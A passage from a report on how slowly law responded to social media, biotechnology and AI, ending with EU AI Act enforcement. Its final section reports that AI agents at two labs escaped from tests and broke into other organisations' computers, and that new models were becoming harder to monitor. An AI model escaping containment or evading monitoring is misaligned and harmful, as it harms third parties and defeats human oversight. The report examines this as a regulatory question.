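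Free speech was the main difficulty. The bill of March 2022 would have required the biggest platforms to address some material that was legal but harmful to adults. Opponents called this censorship, and ministers removed the duty that November. The act was also long and complicated; Slaughter and May's *Online Safety Act becomes law, but with phased entry into force* (2023) reports criticism of it as "complex and incoherent". The British lag also looks longer because it is counted from a white paper, which comes earlier in the process than a draft law. Counted from the draft bill, adoption took two years and five months, only seven months longer than the DSA.

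Even after the law passed, most of its duties did not take effect until Ofcom, the communications regulator, had written codes of practice. Companies had to comply with the rules on illegal content from 17 March 2025, almost six years after the white paper, and with the rules on children from 25 July.

Australia had the fastest procedure and probably the least settled evidence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a plan for a minimum age on social media in September 2024, the government introduced a bill on 21 November, and Parliament passed it on 29 November. A Senate committee gave the public about a day to comment. Researchers still disagreed about how much social media harms teenagers. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. In December 2023, the US National Academies reviewed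 the research and did not find that it showed harm to adolescent health across the population. Neither finding rules out serious harm to some children, which an average can hide. Parents and politicians who were convinced by individual cases of harm did not want to wait for better studies.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

Germany imposed its first penalty in July 2019, when the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for reporting too few complaints. In the first half of 2018, Facebook had counted 1,704 reported posts under the act, mainly because its complaint form was hard to find, while YouTube and Twitter had each counted more than 200,000.

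The European Commission opened its first formal case under the DSA, against X (formerly Twitter), in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. The fine came nearly five years after the DSA was proposed and almost 22 years after Facebook launched. By late July 2026, the Commission lists two more fines, both for shopping sites, of €200 million for Temu in May and €550 million for AliExpress in July. The three cases took 19 to 28 months from opening to fine.

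The Commission fined X over its paid "verified" badges, its advertising database and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. It fined the shopping sites for failing to deal properly with illegal products. None of these fines required the Commission to decide which opinions people may post. Even so, the Associated Press' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) warned that X's fine could revive a dispute with Washington over free speech.

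Cases about how a platform affects its users have moved more slowly. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, and in November 2026 it told the company to change its recommendation feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and on 3 December 2026 it published a preliminary finding that the company had failed to protect people from scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had stayed largely the same through four of Meta's annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding before any fine.

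The Commission can get results sooner when it threatens to act before an investigation is over. On 22 April 2024 it warned that it might suspend the rewards that the new TikTok Lite app gave people for watching videos. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding promise to keep them out of the EU.

British enforcement began with smaller companies. Ofcom's director for online safety reported 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Only two providers had paid, contributing £135,000, or less than 2 per cent of the total. Most of the companies were overseas, and some had arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site merely because its owner has not paid a fine.

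Companies may change their services even if they don't pay their fines. Ofcom (2026) reports that a pornography provider introduced age checks as the regulator fined it £730,000 in September. Large companies with British assets would find it harder to avoid paying, but Ofcom opened its investigation into Meta's risk assessments only on 6 October 2026, about a year and a half after the first duties became enforceable.

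AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that platforms in Australia had removed more than 5 million accounts held by under-16s by June 2026. But a British study found that 85 per cent of Australians aged 12 to 15 still used social media three months after the ban began, according to Reuters' *Australia PM* (2026). Both figures can be true because one child can have several accounts, open new ones, or watch videos without an account. The government decided to double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and give its regulator more power to demand evidence. By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026).

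The law's validity was also still in doubt. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (McGuirk, 2026) describes two challenges that the High Court heard in early November. A rights group argued that the ban violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit made similar arguments about privacy and political expression, and said it did not belong in the same category as the other platforms.

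### Would earlier laws have helped?

The length of a lag does not show how much harm it caused, because nobody can observe what an earlier law would have done. If Britain had passed its Online Safety Act in 2009, platforms might have built age checks before they had hundreds of millions of users, when redesign was cheaper. But Instagram and TikTok did not exist then, so Parliament would probably have written rules for public profiles and chat rooms and had to revise them later. The United States did legislate early with Section 230, but nobody can observe how the internet would have grown under the Prodigy ruling instead. American platforms might have stopped moderating, hired more moderators or stayed small.

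Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of a law that did pass. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied the German act and found that posts became less hateful. Anti-refugee hate crimes also fell more in towns where more people used far-right social media, by about 1 per cent for each standard deviation of such use. This suggests the act did some good after 2017. That effect can't simply be multiplied by the 13 years before the act, because for much of that time far fewer Germans used Facebook and the refugee crisis had not begun.

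## How long law took to respond to biotechnology

Most governments were slow to make laws for social media, but scientists began to worry about genetic engineering before anyone had done it. American laboratories had rules for it more than six years before a company could sell the first product. However, the developer of an engineered salmon waited twenty years for American permission, and a European legal definition from 2001 fitted a 2012 method so badly that lawmakers spent years replacing part of it.

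### From a phone call to federal guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz told a summer course that she planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed that part of the work.

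Berg's laboratory joined viral and bacterial DNA in a test tube in 1972. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had spliced together DNA from two sources and put the result into living *E. coli*. His audience asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: those giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those inserting DNA from animal viruses. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* calls this the first voluntary moratorium on experiments in a new field of research.

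About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They disagreed sharply until somebody suggested ranking experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the rank. The precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench, for the lowest risk, to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out, for the highest. Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, also proposed using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed that most work should restart but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. Four or five people voted against the final statement.

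The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted that statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

| Start event | Interim rules, 28 February 1975 | NIH guidelines, 23 June 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Pollack's call to Berg, 28 June 1971 | 3 years 8 months | 5 years |
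| First recombinant DNA published, October 1972 | 2 years 4 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Boyer's conference talk, June 1973 | 1 year 8 months | 3 years |
| Public call for a pause, 18 July 1974 | 7 months | 1 year 11 months |
| US approval of the first product, human insulin, 28 October 1982 | minus 7 years 8 months | minus 6 years 4 months |

### Why the NIH could act quickly

The NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone. It could reach only its own staff and the people who held its grants and contracts (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). In 1975 that was nearly enough, because few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research and most of them depended on public money. A researcher who ignored the guidelines risked losing a grant, which made the guidelines stronger than ordinary soft law, though only for people who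 wanted NIH funding. One supplier of the enzymes that cut DNA shipped them with a notice that buyers must not use them for the postponed experiments.

The NIH took 16 months to turn the Asilomar conference statement into guidelines. Its committee's first full draft was much laxer than the conference's recommendations, and 48 biologists signed a protest against it. The committee tightened the draft in December 1975. Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director that summer, then held public hearings, although many scientists wanted to keep the public out.

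Existing law helped too, even before any court had heard a case. On the third evening at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained how an injured person might sue a laboratory, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up in charge of recombinant DNA. By Fredrickson's account, this frightened the scientists into uniting. The threat of Easterbrook's general law may work best when the people threatened are few and can all meet in one room.

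The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* also sensibly recommended stricter protection at first, with changes as knowledge improved. Later studies found the worst fears unfounded, and the NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978. Starting with strict rules avoids part of the Collingridge dilemma, because researchers who have built safer laboratories than necessary will rarely fight looser rules. But people have to accept the strict rules while they know little. That was easier in 1975, when the technique had no practical application yet, so nobody had a product to withdraw.

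Katja Grace examined Asilomar for the research institute MIRI (2015) and concluded that the dangers in question were relatively immediate. The scientists feared for people in and around their own laboratories, in experiments they were about to do. People often cite Asilomar as proof that experts can act on dangers well in advance, but it is weaker evidence that these scientists would have stopped work over a danger decades away.

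### What Asilomar left out

The most obvious gap in the NIH guidelines was that they did not bind private companies that took no federal money. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Several bills in Congress would have regulated recombinant DNA research, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied to keep the subject with the NIH. The United States still has no general federal statute on such research, so by that measure the lag continues.

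Officials filled some of the gap by other means. Joseph Califano, the US health secretary from 1977, told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to announce that it would approve recombinant products only if their makers had followed the NIH's guidelines. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed a binding ordinance in February 1977. Time's *Doomsday* called its standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's. In 1978, about three and a half years after Asilomar, Britain required all laboratories, including commercial ones, to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation, under a general workplace safety act of 1974.

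Even within universities, the NIH had less control than the guidelines suggested. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) mentions a breach of the rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. Grant money is a good way to influence people who have little else to gain, but by the late 1970s some of these scientists were also thinking about patents and companies.

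Historians also complain more broadly that Asilomar reduced a debate about the future of humanity to one about laboratory safety. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) traces that debate to around 1960, when the Nobel laureate Hermann Muller was publicly proposing cloning exceptional people. West German critics connected such ideas with Nazi eugenics. The Asilomar organisers set these questions aside. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, 2025). The meeting also avoided biological weapons, which *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* describes as one of its most significant and least studied aspects.

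The guest list made this outcome likely. Berg chose the scientists himself, and the guests included four lawyers but no representatives of organisations. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that this kind of self-regulation wins public acquiescence for a while but eventually leads to distrust. That is plausible, but public suspicion of genetic engineering has had other causes too, and there is no way to test whether a wider guest list would have reduced it.

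The narrow agenda probably explains much of the speed. In four days, 150 biologists could agree on laboratory precautions such as airlocks, but they could hardly have agreed on human cloning. The short lags in the table therefore apply only to laboratory safety. Governments had to start again on rules for crops, food animals and human embryos.

### Old statutes and new directives

The NIH's arrangement began to fail when scientists wanted to release modified organisms outdoors. In 1983 the agency approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Activists sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the NIH had not properly studied the test's environmental effects.

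The White House responded with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which it proposed in December 1984 and published in final form on 26 June 1986. The framework was based on the view that a product's risk depends on what the product is rather than how it is made. It created no new law and divided the work among agencies under existing statutes. The FDA regulated food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture regulated plants, and the EPA regulated microbes used as pesticides.

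The framework came 13 years and eight months after the first recombinant DNA, but ten months before the first authorised outdoor test of modified bacteria, in April 1987. The FDA had not needed the framework to approve medicines. In 1982 it approved human insulin made by modified bacteria under the same law as any other drug, about five months after the application. Cooperation between the agencies was less successful. Fredrickson reports that by 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend the framework's coordinating committee until it was reformed.

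European governments mostly preferred to pass new laws, and in West Germany the lack of one delayed a medicine already on sale in the United States. In November 1989 a court in Kassel stopped the chemical company Hoechst from running a plant to make insulin with modified bacteria, because parliament had never passed a law allowing such plants. A German genetic engineering act took effect the following July.

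On 23 April 1990 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted two directives, one on work with genetically modified microbes in closed facilities and one on the release of modified organisms into the environment. The directives came 17 and a half years after the first recombinant DNA, but almost six years before British supermarkets began selling purée from modified tomatoes in 1996. Even with these laws in place, the EU approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Several governments blocked new crops while they waited for tougher rules, and in March 2001 the EU replaced the release directive with a stricter one, which added monitoring after approval and limited each approval to ten years.

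### Twenty years for a salmon

The clearest case of delay arose under existing US statutes. In 1989 Canadian researchers gave Atlantic salmon a growth hormone gene from another salmon species and a genetic switch from the ocean pout, an eel-like fish. The salmon reached market size in about half the usual time. In 1995 the company that became AquaBounty approached the FDA about selling them.

No statute mentioned genetically engineered animals. The FDA decided to treat the inserted DNA as a veterinary drug, because the law's definition of a drug includes articles intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. It did not publish formal guidance on this reading until January 2009. Its staff and outside advisers reviewed the evidence on a genetically engineered salmon at a public meeting in September 2010, and the agency approved the fish on 19 November 2015.

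The delay was about 20 years from the company's first approach, six years and ten months from the guidance, or five years and two months from the meeting. Only the two shorter figures are useful for judging how fast the FDA worked once it had settled its procedure. The agency did not cause all of the 20-year delay, because in the early years the company was still producing the studies the FDA needed. Politics probably added to the two shorter delays. Members of Congress from Alaska, which has a large wild salmon industry, fought the approval, and the FDA did not publish a draft environmental assessment until December 2012, more than half a year after preparing it.

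A month after the approval, Congress told the FDA to keep the fish off the market until the government had decided how to label it. The agency lifted its import ban in March 2019, and American sales began in 2021, about 26 years after the company approached the agency. Canada approved the fish for food in 2016, and customers there were buying it by 2017.

Caution was reasonable because fish that escape and breed cannot be recalled. AquaBounty's safeguards included making its salmon sterile and raising them in tanks on land. Yet even after two decades, a federal judge ruled in November 2020 that the FDA had not properly assessed what would happen if the fish escaped and established themselves in the wild, an analysis that might have justified the long wait.

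It is also unclear how much the public lost. Several large retailers had promised not to stock the salmon, and AquaBounty stopped farming fish in December 2024. The greater loss may be the animals that other companies never tried to develop, which is Thierer's argument about unseen harms. The FDA did not approve another engineered animal for food until December 2020, when it approved a pig, but that gap doesn't show whether developers were discouraged or had nothing worth selling.

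### Gene editing under an old European definition

European law defines a genetically modified organism partly by how it was made. Under the 2001 directive, it is an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. The directive exempts mutagenesis, which means deliberately causing mutations. Plant breeders had long done this by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which change genes at random, and growing the few plants that turned out useful.

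In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described a way to use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Breeders can use it to cause a particular mutation without leaving foreign DNA in the plant. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) calls it the most prominent of the "new genomic techniques". The directive was written before the technique existed, and its wording did not settle whether the exemption applied.

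Farmers' and environmental groups took the question to a French court, which referred it to the EU's Court of Justice in October 2016 (*Case C-528/16*). On 25 July 2018 the Court ruled that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record. The law firm Sidley (2018) explains that the judges relied on the directive's purpose, as stated in its preamble, and did not answer their Advocate-General's argument that the preamble could not be used to narrow the exemption. The Court also thought that the newer methods might carry risks similar to those of older genetic modification, and that breeders could use them to produce altered varieties much faster.

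The Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson had a gene-edited cabbage in his garden at the time of the ruling. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he told *Nature* (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2018). Oddly, the ruling exempted a plant with many random mutations from radiation but required full authorisation for a plant with one deliberate mutation. If the two had identical DNA, no laboratory could tell them apart.

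| Start event | New regulation adopted, 17 June 2026 | New regulation applies, 17 July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CRISPR method described, June 2012 | 14 years | 16 years 1 month |
| Court ruling, 25 July 2018 | 7 years 11 months | 10 years |
| Commission proposal, 5 July 2023 | 2 years 11 months | 5 years |

Preparing a proposal was the longest stage after the ruling. National ministers asked for a study in November 2019. The Commission published it in April 2021 and concluded that the old law was unfit for plants from some of the new techniques. It then spent another two years holding consultations and assessing the options. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 4 December 2025, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. Passing the law took 35 months, slightly less than the average for laws that go to a second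 reading.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding will be exempt from the rules on genetic modification once a national or EU authority has checked that their genetic changes are within limits on size and number. Plants with more complex changes will still need authorisation, as will any edited to tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the old rules apply to all these plants until July 2028. The Commission still has to adopt the detailed measures needed to apply the regulation, and it asked for evidence on them in August.

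The European Commission explains the reform by saying that scientific advances "outpaced the existing framework". But people who wanted strict rules experienced no lag, because the Court read the directive as having covered gene-edited plants since before anyone could make them. Breeders had six years of uncertainty, followed by a delay that will have lasted a decade by 2028. The reform leaves the old definition in place elsewhere, and Regnault-Roger and colleagues note that the EU still has no separate pathway for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

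American regulators reached the opposite result on the same technique. The Department of Agriculture's rules dated from 1987 and depended on whether a plant might be a pest, usually because developers had used DNA from one. In April 2016 the department told a scientist that it would not regulate his CRISPR-edited mushroom, which contained no such DNA. Both governments were applying old wording to a new method. That wording covered more than many scientists wanted in the first case, and it let the American product through for reasons that had little to do with its safety.

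### Why British embryo law took twelve years

Britain was slow to take up the sort of question that Asilomar had avoided. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham on 25 July 1978. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982. Its members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and social workers. In July 1984 they recommended a licensing authority for clinics and laboratories, and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Around the fifteenth day a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins.

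Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act on 1 November 1990, 12 years and three months after the birth of the first IVF baby and a little over six years after the Warnock report. Doctors and scientists had some oversight before the Act, because the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985. The government published a consultation paper in 1986 and a white paper in 1987.

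If Parliament had acted sooner, it would probably have passed a very different law. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, and the bill failed only because opponents used up the time for debate. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research. Scientists had spent the intervening years explaining their work to members of Parliament, and doctors had just begun to use embryo testing to help families avoid serious inherited diseases. People who believe that an embryo has a right to life can fairly object that the delay helped supporters of research win.

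Cloning soon put the act's definition of an embryo in doubt. The act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but the scientists who announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997 had made her without fertilisation. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed with an anti-abortion group that the act did not cover cloned human embryos. Within 19 days, Parliament made it a crime to place such an embryo in a woman. In March 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the act had covered cloned embryos all along, because Parliament had meant to regulate every live human embryo outside the body.

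The British judges and the EU's Court of Justice each looked to the purpose of an old law to extend it to a new method. Such a broad reading does less damage when the agency applying the law can approve projects in practice. The British authority could examine and license individual projects, and in August 2004 it allowed a team in Newcastle to create cloned embryos for research. Gene-edited crops covered by the EU directive faced an authorisation system that few developers thought worth attempting.

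Parliament revised the act in 2008 and kept the 14-day limit. For decades the limit had barely restricted research, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016, 32 years after Warnock's committee proposed the limit, two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

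## The drafting and application of the EU AI Act

Europe's definition of a genetically modified organism became outdated because it depended on how breeders had altered the plant. When the European Commission planned a law on artificial intelligence, it tied most duties to how a system is used, so that the rules would still apply if engineers changed their methods. It proposed this approach in a white paper on 19 February 2020. The best-known language model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-2, could write a few plausible paragraphs before becoming incoherent. That October, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, Europe's heads of government asked the Commission for "a clear, objective definition" of high-risk AI.

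The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft banned a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or assesses borrowers. It also required that people using a chatbot be told they were dealing with a machine. It set no new requirements for most other AI. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to count as high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024).

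A system's risk class depended mainly on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its supplier had specified. This suits a program that ranks CVs, but a large language model can rank CVs, write poems and fix software, and its developer need not specify any of these uses. Under the draft, the developer only had to cooperate with its customers. A firm that built a recruitment tool on the model had to meet all the high-risk duties, including those on training data, even though only the developer knew what data it had used. Kutterer explains that the Commission mostly had in mind models trained for one task, such as classifying images, and assumed that firms would get the information they needed from their suppliers.

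OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3, a model without a fixed purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and write simple code after seeing a few examples. But OpenAI still had a waiting list in April 2021, and few Europeans outside the industry had used the model.

### How general-purpose models entered the draft

The presidency of the Council, where national ministers worked on the draft, passes to another country every six months, and the Council's approach to general-purpose AI changed with it. Slovenia's version of November 2021 explicitly excluded such AI. In the first half of 2022, France added a title that applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency kept this extension but left the details to a later Commission measure because the governments disagreed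 about them.

The ministers adopted the Czech version on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, and by January it had more than 100 million users. Kutterer points out that the ministers' text had a large gap, since a developer could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

Parliament was slower. Its committees spent much of 2021 disputing which of them should lead, and members later proposed more than 3,000 amendments. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Members wanted to impose duties on every developer of a "foundation model", a large model on which other companies build their products. Developers would have had to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, and to involve independent experts. Those whose models generate text or images would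 also have had to publish summaries of the copyrighted works used in training.

Spain, which took over the Council presidency in July 2023, suggested two tiers, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* recounts that on 10 November Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and asked for codes of conduct instead. Another law firm's note, Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributes this to pressure from AI companies in the three countries. The French developer Mistral AI had complained loudly about the cost of complying. But Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) found that an alliance of smaller European firms wanted the duties. Many such firms would buy models rather than make them, and without rules for developers they would have carried the legal burden.

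The negotiators had little time, because Spain's presidency ended in December and Europeans would elect a new Parliament in June. The Commission drafted a compromise that kept the two tiers but weakened the duties. Final talks began on 6 December, the day Google announced Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and the negotiators reached a deal three days later.

Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model must document how the model was trained and tested, explain its abilities and limits to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the upper tier, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of models that anyone may download and modify are exempt from some of the basic duties, unless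 the models are in the upper tier.

Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, and the Council approved it on 21 May, eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Parliament caused more of the delay than the Council, unlike with the data protection and ePrivacy laws. The Council took 19 and a half months to settle its position and Parliament took almost 26, so the Council waited half a year before talks could start. The talks took less than six months, and the legal checks, translation and formal votes took another five.

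### A threshold of 10^25 operations

Stanford CRFM wanted to divide the two tiers by a model's effect on society, measured by, for example, the number of users or of products built on it, and to let officials set the threshold later. The negotiators instead chose the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A developer can calculate this total before releasing a model, but nobody can count its users until afterwards.

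For a language model, a common estimate of the total is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to 3 × 10^25, roughly a hundred times as much.

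The idea of a compute threshold came up late in the negotiations, and Kutterer reports that the proposed figures ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. GPT-3 would have exceeded the lowest figure by a factor of 300, while perhaps no model then on sale would have reached the highest. A paper by AI researchers had offered 10^26 as an example in July 2023. By 7 December, the negotiators' compromise text automatically placed any model above 10^25 in the upper tier, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

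The legal scholar Philipp Hacker objected within days that the threshold of 10^25 operations was too high. Hacker (2023) counted only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models above it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to single out the most advanced models, and puts the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros. The threshold therefore marked the frontier in late 2023. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^25 operations, and Kutterer found it unclear how the figure related to dangerous abilities.

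The negotiators allowed for the threshold to misclassify models in both directions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission must also change the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

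### Duties without enforcement

The Act's duties start on different dates, and a 2026 amendment changed some of those dates. The last column gives the time from the Act's proposal on 21 April 2021 to each date, rounded to the nearest month.

| Part of the Act | Start date set in 2024 | Start date after the 2026 amendment | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged | 45 months |
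| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged | 51 months |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged | 63 months |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 79 months |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 87 months |

The Act describes model providers' duties in general terms and relies on a voluntary code of practice to set out how they can comply. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. They were due to finish by 2 May 2025 but published it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. The Commission published its guidelines on who had to comply eight days later. The guidelines set a second, lower threshold. As PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* summarises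 them, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. GPT-3 would have exceeded that threshold in 2020.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that don't sign still have the same duties and must show another way of meeting them. Developers have until August 2027 to meet these duties for models they released before August 2025.

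The Commission could not penalise companies for breaking the model rules during the first year they applied. Its AI Office, which is responsible for the rules, could ask companies for information and access to models but could not compel them to comply until August 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rules began to apply, so a generation of frontier models went on sale in Europe before anyone could enforce the rules.

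### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce risks and, as a last resort, withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a company also risks a fine for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering changes, the Commission usually holds talks with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

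Few people do this work. In June Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the safety unit and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. The counts may differ slightly because they were made on different dates or included different people. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so the extra staff could not arrive until after the first months of enforcement.

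Outside advisers cover part of the shortfall. The Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel on 1 June 2026, two months before its powers began, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Panel members can judge evidence, but they have other jobs and do not replace full-time inspectors. An open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* complains that the heaviest duties depend on what developers report about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check these reports, including how much computation a developer used, which decides the model's tier.

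The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, described the earlier supervision as very cooperative and found that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers in the upper tier had to answer extra questions. Virkkunen said the Office wanted to know how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Office also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, many of which had published little or nothing about their training data (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

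That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers, including Hugging Face's in July. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission requested further information on how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

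By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies. The EU's first cases against online platforms took 19 to 28 months from opening to fine. At that pace, the first fine under the AI Act's rules for AI models would come between mid-2028 and spring 2029, more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

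The Commission may also fail to show that the rules apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these agents escaped during tests. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. Stanciuc says the Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. This argument is more plausible where a company already sells the model in Europe, because its duty to assess that model's risks has then begun. It looks weaker for an experimental model that has never been on sale.

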